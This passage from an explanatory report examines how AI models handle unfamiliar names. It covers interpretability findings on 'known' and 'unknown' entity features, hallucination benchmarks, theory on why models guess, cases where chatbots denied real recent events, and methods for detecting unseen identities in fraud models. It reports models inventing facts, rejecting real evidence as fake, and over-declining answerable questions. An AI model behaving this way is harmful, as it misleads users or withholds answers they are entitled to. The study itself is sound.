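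The researchers first sorted names into known and unknown by testing what the model could recall. They took about 34,700 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata, along with facts about each, and asked the model to supply the facts. A name counted as *known* if the model got at least two facts right and as *unknown* if it got all of them wrong. The researchers left out the names in between.

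A name that is unknown in this sense may still have appeared in training, because the model may have read about a song and retained nothing. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some labels are wrong, since a model can guess a fact correctly or know a name but miss the particular facts they chose. Lucky guesses were probably easier for films, which had six kinds of fact, including genre, than for players, who had three.

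The next step was to find something inside the model that differed between the two groups. At each layer, a language model holds a list of numbers for every token, and these numbers mix many concepts together. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns to rewrite the list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b.

Here *x* is the model's list of numbers, each *d* is a pattern, each *a* is the strength of that pattern, and *b* is a constant. Most of the strengths are zero for any given token. Researchers usually call these patterns *features* and can often work out what a feature responds to by looking at the texts that activate it.

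Ferrando and colleagues read the features at the last token of each name, where the model has already processed the whole name. They gave each feature a separation score:

score for "unknown" = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it.

A feature that is active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones scores 0.75 for "unknown". The score for "known" is the feature's activation rate on known names minus its rate on unknown ones.

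A feature could score well just by responding to obscure basketball players. To find a more general one, the researchers took each feature's lowest score across the four types of name and chose the feature for which this was highest. They also excluded any feature that was active on more than 2% of random tokens. The best and most general features were in the middle layers. In the smaller Gemma model, scores rose until about the ninth layer and then levelled off.

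The best "unknown" feature responded to "Michael Joordan", the made-up film title "20 Angry Men" and the made-up Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". The "known" feature responded to names such as LeBron James and to the real titles, "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". "Turquoise" and "submarine" are both ordinary words, so the "unknown" feature must depend on how they combine. It was also more active on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. These songs are a useful check because their labels did not come from the model's own answers.

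### What happens when researchers change the signal

A feature can accompany unfamiliar names without having any effect on the answer. To test for an effect, Ferrando and colleagues added the feature's pattern to the model's numbers while it was working:

new x = x + αd,

where α sets how strongly they push. They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. Without any change, it declined to answer some of them. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, it declined almost 100% of them, for all four types of name. The same change made it decline a question about a famous basketball player.

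Strengthening the "known" feature reduced Gemma's refusals only slightly, but it could lead the model to invent facts. Gemma normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, but it answered as if he were real when the feature was strengthened.

These pushes were about twice the size of the list of numbers they changed, so they may show a stronger effect than the feature has in normal use. Removing the feature is better evidence of its normal role. When Ferrando and colleagues altered the model's weights so that no component could produce the "unknown" pattern, refusals fell sharply. Pushing had weaker effects in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

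The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base version of Gemma, which Google had not yet trained to chat. Google trains the chat version to decline some questions, partly to reduce invented answers. Features from the base version also controlled refusals in the chat version, so Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training used an existing familiarity signal.

The same features also affect whether the model can retrieve a fact. Language models use components called *attention heads* to move information between tokens. In Gemma 2, early heads gather the parts of a name into its last token. Later heads extract a fact associated with the name, such as a player's team, and carry it to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

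Each head gives every earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights with softmax, the formula that also produces the probabilities for the next token. Suppose there are only two tokens, and the name scores 3 and the other scores 1. The name gets 88% of the weight. If its score drops to 0, its weight falls to 27%, and much less information about the person reaches the answer.

Ferrando and colleagues found that the attention heads that fetch facts gave more weight to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" feature lowered this weight, even for famous names, and strengthening the "known" feature raised it. An active "unknown" feature can therefore make the model both more likely to decline to answer and less able to find the fact.

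Asking Gemma what it knew was much less informative than measuring its internal signal. When asked if it was sure it knew a certain player or song, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Strengthening the two features moved its answer in the expected direction, but only slightly.

### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) reports a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The researchers traced which features activated or suppressed one another as the model answered individual prompts.

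When asked in a chat which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. A group of "can't answer" features produced this reply. Features active in any conversation with a user switch these on, so the model tends to decline by default. "Unknown name" features strengthen this tendency, and they also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

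Michael Jordan's name activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". The researchers tested this account by strengthening the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, and the model named a sport for him. The technical study describes the choice of sport as seemingly random and gives chess as an example, but Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says the model chose chess "quite consistently".

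Unexpectedly, strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, whereas strengthening Gemma's "unknown" feature could make it refuse a question about a famous player. The researchers also had to strengthen the features far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects. They concluded they had found only part of the mechanism. Their account rests on a handful of names because tracing even a short prompt took a few hours of human work.

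The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the model lacks the fact that the user wants. The researchers asked Claude to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. Karpathy's name had weakly activated several of the "known" features, which suppressed the tendency to decline. When the researchers weakened those features enough, Claude declined. It also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, without any such intervention.

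The default "I don't know" response can also stay on when the model has the answer. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results, a researcher told Claude 3.5 Haiku to act as a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. The model said it didn't know, although it answered correctly without the role. Features for speaking as a child had strengthened the "I don't know" response, so that response doesn't depend only on what the model can recall.

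Claude's tendency to decline is partly similar to a decision tree's fixed direction for unseen categories. Both are defaults that decide the outcome unless something specific to the merchant or person overrides them. A tree that sends every unseen merchant left gives merchant 8842 a result without any evidence about that merchant. Claude's tendency to decline likewise applies to Batkin before the model has retrieved anything about him.

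But a tree checks merchants against an exact list, so a number it has never seen always gets the default. Claude has no list of names, and its "known" features can be partly active, as they were for Karpathy. Mere familiarity with a name can then switch the default off. Users can also see when a chatbot has declined to answer, whereas merchant 8842's fraud score looks like any other score.

The defaults have different origins too. In randomForest, the direction came from a zero that the software stored for a missing average, while Anthropic trained Claude to avoid guessing. Outside a chat, Claude behaves more like the tree. When the researchers gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball".

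### When a familiar name still gets a wrong answer

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) studied the difference between familiarity and accuracy on a larger scale than the single example of Karpathy. It tested four versions of Bielik, a family of Polish language models, with between 1.5 and 11 billion parameters. For each of four types of name (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), it used 42 famous names, 42 obscure but real ones and 42 invented ones. The study classed names as famous based on how well known they were, whether or not the model could recall anything about them.

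One of Brzezinka's measures, taken before the model had produced any of its answer, was how concentrated the activity is among the neurons of a layer. The measure is 1 if a single neuron out of 100 carries all the activity, and 0.01 if all 100 are equally active. The study did not use sparse autoencoders.

The better of two such measures separated famous names from invented ones with an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00 for every model and type of name, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Picking the best layer inflates such scores, but the same procedure rarely got above 0.74 with randomly shuffled labels. Scores for famous names against obscure real ones were just as high, at 0.96 to 1.00, so the signal can't depend on some oddity of the invented names.

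Brzezinka also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal numbers, on one type of name and tested it on another. The AUC averaged 0.92 to 0.99, depending on the model. The big drops all involved cities, where the question began with "What is" instead of "Who is". When the questions about cities and writers used the same neutral wording, a probe trained on writers worked almost perfectly on cities. So a probe that seems to detect unfamiliar names can also be picking up the wording of the question.

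The familiarity signal was already near its maximum in the smallest model, but the answers were not. Brzezinka had each model answer five times about each famous athlete, and another AI model graded the answers. The strict grading required all five to be fully correct, and it also failed some answers because they had been cut short. The lenient grading allowed harmless omissions:

| Bielik model | Athletes fully correct, strict | Athletes correct, lenient |
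|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model could therefore recognize the footballer Robert Lewandowski's name and still be likely to get his career wrong. Small models often identified an athlete correctly and then added an invented achievement.

The Bielik models also made almost no use of the familiarity signal. In 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, they declined twice and hedged once. This fits Ferrando and colleagues' suggestion that a model can have such a signal before any training teaches it to decline. An operator who finds the signal inside a model therefore can't assume that the model will act on it.

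Signals that separate right answers from wrong ones are weaker. Ferrando and colleagues looked for such a signal in an earlier small Gemma chat model, leaving out the questions it declined to answer. Their best feature had an AUC of 0.73, but it also responded to ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a news report on a fire whose cause is still under investigation. For famous athletes, Brzezinka's best probe reached 0.93 in the largest Bielik model, but the results varied so much between models and grading rules that Brzezinka calls this only suggestive.

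These experiments used small or older models and mostly tested the same few types of name, usually in a short question about one person or thing. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) extends the idea to long answers and to models with 70 billion parameters. Its probes check each token as the model writes and flag names and other specific details that are probably made up. They did much better than methods based on the model's uncertainty about its next word. Although the probes were trained only on invented entities, they also picked out wrong answers to mathematics problems, so they probably respond to something broader than an unfamiliar name.

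## What do language models say about things that do not exist or are newer than their training?

A signal that a name is unfamiliar can't show why. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about Storyhouse, a bookshop in Hong Kong. Someone may have made the name up, the shop may have opened last month, or it may be so small that the training text hardly mentioned it. The question is the same in all three cases, and the model has no information about the shop in any.

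A model can make two opposite errors about a name it doesn't know. *False acceptance* means answering a question about a non-existent thing as if it existed, for example by describing the stock of an invented shop. *False denial* means declaring that a real thing doesn't exist or that a real event didn't happen. Suppose 100 questions name things unknown to the model, 60 of them real and 40 invented. Treating every name as real produces 40 false acceptances, and treating every name as invented produces 60 false denials. If the model has only the name to go on, reducing one error tends to increase the other. A model that replies that it has no information makes neither error, but it leaves the 60 questions about real things unanswered.

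### Names made from parts of real ones

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) measured false acceptance in 13 models from 2024. They made one set of 8,000 names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines by mixing the parts of real names. They recombined words from a database of more than 145,000 species and other biological groups into names such as "Penapis lusitanica", then checked that the database didn't contain the result. They did the same with a list of 250,000 medicines.

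For the second set, language models generated 1,950 names of businesses, events and products, including Storyhouse. Models often recognise that a name they made up isn't real, so two models proposed names and a third combined them. The researchers searched the web for these names to make sure none existed. They checked the mixed names in the first set only against the databases. Biologists have described well over a million species, so a few of those mixed names could be real.

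The table shows how often nine of the models accepted the names. The last column comes from a separate test of 5,000 short questions about facts on Wikipedia, where declining to answer counted as an error:

| Model | Accepted mixed names | Accepted generated names | Declined Wikipedia questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5% | 2.3% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 6.6% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.7% | 7.3% | 52.0% |
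| Qwen2.5 14B | 48.1% | 11.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.5% | 13.4% | 56.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.7% | 21.5% | 22.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9% | 14.8% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 18.7% | 4.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7% | 78.0% | 7.8% |

The paper's results table clearly shows that all 13 models accepted mixed names more often than generated ones, although its discussion states the reverse. A likely reason for the higher acceptance is that mixed names such as "Penapis lusitanica" look just like the names of thousands of obscure real species.

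Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest false acceptance, but it declined more than half of the Wikipedia questions. It answered about 32% of them correctly and 12% incorrectly, while GPT-4o answered 53% correctly and 43% incorrectly. The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models give a closer comparison. Version 3.3 declined far fewer Wikipedia questions than version 3.1, and correct answers rose from 30% to 40%. But wrong answers rose from 18% to 40%, and version 3.3 accepted many more invented names.

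The trade-off isn't strict, since Qwen2.5 14B did better than Claude 3 Sonnet in all three columns. The downside of declining is also hard to measure. Bang and colleagues assume that every model could have learned the Wikipedia facts in training, but a model that read a fact and didn't retain it is right to decline.

### Sixty thousand terms that do not exist

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built a much larger test from 62,411 non-existent terms and names. Their software made each term by replacing half the words of a real one with other words, some of them blends. For example, it turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry" by blending "enteric" and "macromolecule". It made each name by joining a common pattern such as "Battle for" to a rarer word such as "Wagner". It then discarded any term or name that occurred in a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens of text.

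A phrase can have a clear meaning even if it appears nowhere in all that text. In the non-existent term "levamisole dermatitis", levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a doctor could reasonably guess what the phrase means. The test counts a plain definition of it as a hallucination. About half of the collection is medical terms like this one.

The researchers tested six small models on the full collection and 15 others on subsets of about 1,000 items. Their questions either asked whether the thing existed or presumed that it did, by asking what it meant, when it began or where it took place. On the full collection, the six models averaged 16.2% false acceptance when asked about existence and 33.4% when asked about meaning. These are the results for the subset of names:

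| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.5% | 9.9% | 10.0% | 16.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8.0% | 23.5% | 33.4% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 86.0% | 77.3% | 85.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 3.9% | 57.7% | 38.0% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.3% | 33.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 28.6% | 33.3% | 36.2% |

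GPT-OSS almost always rejected invented names when asked whether they existed, but it accepted two-thirds of them when asked where the events took place. Users who want to know about a battle will usually ask where it happened, so a model that correctly rejects an invented name when asked directly can still mislead them.

Presuming that the thing exists can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B did best on the questions about dates and places. Some of those questions didn't suit their subjects, such as asking where a medical term took place, and the mismatch may have been a cue that something was wrong. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by taking a real question and replacing only the name with a fictional one of the same type.

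The abstract cites an average rate "as high as 86.7% in some cases", which is close to Gemma 3 12B's results on questions about meaning but far above the rates for most of the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, accepted about a third of the invented names. It accepted only 2.8% of the invented terms when asked whether they existed, but 35.0% when asked what they meant. Jung and Gonen tested no Claude model, no GPT-5 or GPT-6, and no Gemini 3 or 4, so we can't tell from their results how often the current leading models make this error.

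Larger models were not reliably better, as the two Qwen models show. Training for a specific field also had mixed effects. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, accepted 47.2% of invented medical terms, compared with 90.1% for the general version. But a legal version of Mistral accepted 89.7% of invented legal terms, compared with 63.8% for the general version.

A model that declines to answer can still say something false. The researchers read 64 responses that declined to answer and found that 23 made specific claims about related things, and 11 of those 23 contained false information.

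Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) ran a narrower test that included some newer models, in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*. They gave 57 models 200 invented names of bacteria, such as "Mycobacterium ferrum", and asked them to rate how much they knew about each one. The models had no access to search. Error rates ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for a small Llama model, with GPT-5 at 2.5%. The test was easier than *PHANTOMBENCH* because the instructions offered "NA" as the answer for an unrecognised species. But GPT-5-nano also marked real species as unknown about twice as often as other models did.

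### Rare things look like invented ones

Jung and Gonen also tested rare real terms and names, which occurred at most 15 times in the text collection, and common ones, which occurred at least 500 times. They compared how often models declined to answer in 64 combinations of model, question type and subset. The rates for invented things had a correlation of 0.755 with the rates for rare things and 0.322 with the rates for common things.

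They conclude that invented names can stand in for rare real ones, which are hard to test in large numbers because someone has to establish the right answers. That seems reasonable for comparing models, but a correlation doesn't show that the rates are equal. The 64 combinations come from only eight models, so they are not independent evidence.

The same correlation implies that models which often decline questions about invented diseases will also tend to decline questions about rare real ones, where a patient may need an answer. The three small models that most often declined questions about invented things also tended to decline more questions about common real ones.

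### Why facts seen once set a floor on errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text, must get some facts wrong even if its training data contain no errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses birthdays as its main example. Einstein's appears in many documents, but another person's may appear only once, in an obituary. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the paper predicts that a base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. As in the Good-Turing estimate, the share of facts seen once is used to estimate the share of questions about facts missing from the training data. The model has to guess those birthdays, and 364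 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

The proof links writing true statements to recognising them. It imagines a test in which half the statements are true and half are random errors. The model passes a statement as true if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible wrong answers. Then

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when recognising) − V/E − δ.

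V is the number of valid answers. The last term, δ, measures *calibration*, or how well the model's probabilities match the training text. It is the difference between how often the model gives answers above the 1/E threshold and how often those answers appear in the training text.

Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and misclassifies all the true statements, which are half of the test. There are two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". No answer has a probability above the threshold, so δ is 0. The formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or 99.5%, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

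A model that always replies "I don't know" never gives a wrong date. Its reply has a probability of 1, but the training text always gives the date, so δ is also 1. The formula's minimum then falls below zero and no longer rules out an error-free model. This is the main reason the argument does not prove that chatbots must invent facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* states that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Later training can teach a model to decline, so that its replies no longer match the training text.

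For facts with no pattern, the full result is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of training facts seen once and N is the number of training facts. It holds with at least 99% probability. With s at 20% and δ at 0, the minimum for a billion facts is about 19%. For a million facts it is only about 8%, because the third term alone takes off 12 points.

The result assumes that the right answer to each question is random and unrelated to the others, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users ask the same mix of questions that appears in the training data. Errors in the training data would raise the real rate. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gave an earlier version without prompts or the option to decline. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier version sets no minimum rate for a large enough training collection without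 an extra assumption about how likely the unseen facts are.

The argument covers questions like those in the training data, so it doesn't directly predict how often models accept invented names such as "Battle for Wagner". It also doesn't explain every error about real things. Models are notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though Kalai and colleagues expect few publications to appear only once in the training data, since authors mention their work in many places. They suggest that a neural network is less reliable than a database for storing titles.

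### When a chatbot calls something real false

Every model is out of date on the day of its release. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026), an independent compilation, lists each model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date when its training data end. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has a cutoff of December 1, 2025 and came out on April 23, 2026. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash came out 16 months after its cutoff. Products, office-holders and software versions that appeared between cutoff and release are missing from a model's training data, and the period the data don't cover grows for as long as people use the model.

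On January 3, 2026, the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. That morning, Wired asked four AI services why this had happened. It used the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." The AI search service Perplexity also got it wrong, while Claude and Gemini did not, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*. Wired's article, *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, reports that Claude first said this hadn't happened as of its January 2025 cutoff, then searched the web and gave a correct summary with ten news sources.

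ChatGPT could have searched the web too. When researchers at Columbia University asked it the same question two days later, it did search and answered correctly, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the search more likely explains the change. Searches take time and computing power, and an automatic step selects which questions need one. Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that its system had marked the question as "likely fraud", which may have led it to use less computation on the answer.

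With search off, a model can reject even good evidence. In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy tried to convince Gemini 3 that the year was 2025. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that he showed it news articles and images, and the model insisted they were fakes. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's training data ended in 2024, and it accepted the date once it could access current information.

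The same error has affected ordinary work. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a writer who asked Gemini 3 to edit a newsletter. The model's instructions gave the date as November 18, 2025, but it treated this as an imagined future and GPT-5 as nonexistent. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a developer describes getting help with a script in April 2025. The model attributed the 2025 dates it was shown to a faulty clock in the developer's computer. When the developer questioned this, the model apologised, then described April 3, 2025 as about a year away.

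Fact-checking is especially vulnerable to this problem because people mostly want to check recent claims. *RealFactBench* (2025) tested models on claims from before 2024 and from after 2025, and found that they did much worse on the newer ones. Earp (2026), in *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, describes a user who already knew the truth. When he asked ChatGPT 5.2 why María Corina Machado had received the prize, the chatbot stuck to a false claim about recent history.

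A model can also be wrong about where its own knowledge ends. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes one that denied knowing about any event from November 2023 onward. According to the paper, training data can run up to a few months past the official cutoff, so a model may deny knowing about events that its training covered.

These reports show that false denials happen, but not how often. Tests with invented names can't measure the rate, because denying that an invented thing exists is always correct. *HalluLens* and *PHANTOMBENCH* both count a flat "that does not exist" as a success, just like "I have no information about that". Training a model to score well on such tests could make it more likely to deny real new things.

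### What does it cost to make a model decline?

Companies can train models to decline to answer when unsure, but most benchmarks discourage this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives only partial credit. On those nine, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while declining earns nothing.

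Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to make four recent models decline more often. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, it declined. The 4,326 questions came from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that all have answers. The table shows the results without and with the double check, calculated from the published scores:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
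|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The double check removed two-thirds of Gemini's wrong answers and one in seven of its correct ones. For GPT-5, it removed about four wrong answers for every correct one. Its value depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, but all four models would rank lower with it on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers. The check also misses any false answer that a model gives consistently.

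Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points and declining earns 0, answering scores better than declining on average only when the chance of being right is above t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, and one with a 70% chance loses an average of 0.2.

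The models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points and no double check, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

### Does search solve the problem?

Search gives a model evidence that the name alone can't. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots with web search often declined questions about terms the researchers had invented, probably because the search found nothing. These terms are the easiest case for search because the researchers chose phrases that didn't appear in a huge collection of web text.

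Real but rare things are harder, because a search may return only a few pages with little detail, and the model can still fill in the rest. In languages with less text online, an empty result is weaker evidence that something doesn't exist, so a model that relies on it will wrongly reject more real things. Hospitals and security agencies may not allow web searches. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* adds that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model that finds nothing useful still scores better by guessing than by declining to answer.

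A published correction doesn't guarantee that a model will answer correctly. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple chatbots repeated misinformation, both before and after Full Fact published articles about it.

Operators can also supply the model with documents, a method called *retrieval*. The model then has to detect when a question assumes something the documents don't support. *RefusalBench* (2025) tests this by altering questions or documents. In one example, the question asks for the chief executive of "InnoTech, the Google subsidiary", and the document gives the chief executive's name but doesn't mention Google. The correct response is to give the name, because the false detail doesn't affect the answer. In another, the question is "What is his job?" and the document never identifies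 the man, so the model should decline to answer.

*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes a model that is meant to get all its facts about particular people, places and events from retrieved documents. Its developers replace the names in all the training text with placeholders so that the model can't learn these facts. They do the same with each question and its documents, then put the real names back into the answer. Storyhouse and Einstein both reach the model as placeholders, so it has no basis for treating a new name as less real than a famous one. But without a document, it also can't give Einstein's date of birth.

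## How can operators detect unseen identities and limit the harm?

Unseen identities become difficult to detect once software replaces them with a default value, so operators can catch them most easily before that step. For example, when a bank's software looks up merchant 8842 and finds no entry, a single line of code could record that the merchant is new. Usually the software fills in a default and passes the payment on without recording this, and after that nothing marks the payment as unusual.

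### Checking identities before they reach the model

The simplest method is a *membership check*. The bank saves a list of every merchant in the training data, with the number of records for each, and looks up each incoming payment's merchant on the list. It logs the result and attaches it to the fraud score. A list of 100 million eight-byte numbers takes up only 0.8 gigabytes.

The list has to come from the data that trained the model now in use, not from the bank's merchant database, which has included 8842 since yesterday. The check must also clean up values the same way the training software did, or a merchant stored as "Cafe Roma" in training will look new when it arrives as "CAFE ROMA". The check still misses one of Au's cases, in which a merchant is in the training file but has no records in a particular branch of the tree.

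Text models have no list of known names to check, so operators have to rely on retrieval and abstention instead.

Data-validation tools apply the same idea to whole batches of records. TensorFlow's *TensorFlow Data Validation Anomalies Reference* gives the exact rule for one of them. The operator lists the values that a field may contain and sets the minimum share of records that must match the list. The tool raises an alarm if

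values not on the list / all values > 1 − minimum share.

If the minimum share of known values is 0.9, the alarm goes off when more than 10% of the values are new. If it is 1, a single new value sets off the alarm.

The tutorial *TensorFlow Data Validation* compares two sets of Chicago taxi records and finds new company names and a new payment type, "Prcard". It then lowers the share of company values that must be on the known list to 0.9 and adds "Prcard" to the list of valid payment types. That list already contained "Pcard", so "Prcard" could be a typing error. Even if it is genuine, adding it to the list only stops the warning, because a model trained earlier still has no records of it. Operators therefore need two lists, one of valid values and one of values in the model's training data.

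Each field needs its own alert. In the earlier example, about 8% of July's payments came from unseen merchants, which is normal for that field, but a new card type should be very rare. If the share of new values in one field of a 20-field table jumps from 0% to 10%, the average over all fields rises by only half a percentage point.

If a field usually contains an unseen value in 8% of payments, chance alone would move the daily rate by about 0.27 percentage points on 10,000 independent payments, so a day at 9% would be worth investigating. Real payments are not fully independent, because one popular new merchant can bring in hundreds, so the variation in past weeks is a better guide. A sudden jump often means that a data format has changed, while a slow rise usually means that the model is becoming outdated.

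General alarms for changes in the data can miss new identities. The TensorFlow tool can also measure the largest change in any single value's share. Suppose 1,000 new merchants each take 0.005% of payments, or 5% in total, and the largest established merchant drops from 1% to 0.95%. No share has changed by more than 0.05 percentage points, which is half the limit that the tutorial sets for taxi companies. With that limit, the alarm would not go off even though 5% of payments go to unseen merchants.

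### Why a confident score is no reassurance

Operators often send a case to a person when the model's score is close to the middle, assuming that a score near 0% or 100% means the model has good evidence. This assumption fails under default routing. If the tree from the earlier example sends unseen merchants left, the unseen merchant 8842 gets a fraud score of 0.7%, the same as merchant 8801, which has 400 payments on record.

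Agreement between trees can mislead in the same way. If a random forest sends every absent category down the left branch, its trees will tend to agree about a new merchant because they all follow the same rule.

The problem also affects *tabular foundation models*, neural networks pretrained on many tables. They take a new table's training records as part of their input and make predictions without further training. One of them, TabDPT, accepts only numbers. *TabReliBench* (2026), a test of such models, therefore numbers the known categories and gives every unseen one the code −1, which TabDPT receives as an ordinary number.

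The bank should therefore store the result of the membership check with the score, so that it can treat a score of 0.7% with no training records differently from a score of 0.7% with 400.

### Testing on identities that the model has never met

An *identity-disjoint test* puts all of a merchant's payments in either the training data or the test data, so it measures how the model handles merchants it never saw in training. A *time-based test* splits the data at a single date and has the same mixture of old and new merchants as live use. The bank needs the time-based test to estimate overall performance and the identity-disjoint test to measure performance on enough new merchants.

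The choice of test can completely change what a good score means. Uddin (2026), in *Who Sent It or How It Moved?*, examined Elliptic2, a public dataset for detecting money laundering in Bitcoin. Each example is a small network of transfers, and its label depends on whether the money came from a criminal source. Uddin compared a gradient boosting model that had 456 inputs with a simple lookup of how often each sender had appeared in suspicious networks during training. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect:

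| Method | Random split | Most senders held out |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.023 | 0.032 |
| Lookup of the sender's record | 0.954 | 0.413 |
| Gradient boosting, all inputs | 0.975 | 0.746 |
| Gradient boosting, no sender information | 0.619 | 0.186 |

On the random split, the lookup, which contains no information about how the money moved, did almost as well as the model. With most senders held out, the model could still partly identify the type of sender, but the pattern of transfers alone was of little use.

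The lookup still scored 0.413, far above chance, because transfers from unseen senders were more likely to be criminal. Most legal transfers came from a few huge services, which Uddin had to leave on both sides of the split because they connect almost everything. Criminal senders were smaller, so they were usually unseen. A rule that only flagged unseen senders scored 0.462. Uddin therefore recommends reporting such a rule's score alongside any identity-disjoint result, so that readers can see how much the model adds.

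The same checks on a related dataset, Elliptic++, found that the model hardly relied on known senders. Its senders are individual Bitcoin addresses, which people often use only once or a few times, and the model's score fell only from 0.986 to 0.892 when those addresses were held out. Results from single splits varied from 0.750 to 0.981, so the bank should repeat the identity-disjoint test with different merchants held out.

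Gupta (2026), in *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, compared test results with live use. The task is to assign a product code to a short description of a purchase, such as "DURACELL 2032 LITHIUM BATT 9CT". Organisations buy the same things repeatedly, so after a random split, about 61% of the test descriptions also appeared in training. On purchases by the state of California, the best simple model was right for 56.0% of the familiar descriptions and 31.9% of the new ones.

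In a commercial product based on this work, human reviewers accepted 32.4% of the suggestions for new descriptions. The close match with 31.9% is probably partly luck, because the customers used their own, much shorter lists of categories, and accepting a suggestion is easier than choosing a code independently. Even so, the product's acceptance rate is much closer to the result for new descriptions than to the one for familiar ones.

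Gupta also held out whole suppliers, but over 40% of the test descriptions were still familiar because different suppliers sell the same goods. A test has to hold out the kind of identity that will be new in deployment. If both merchants and customers will be new, it should hold out both.

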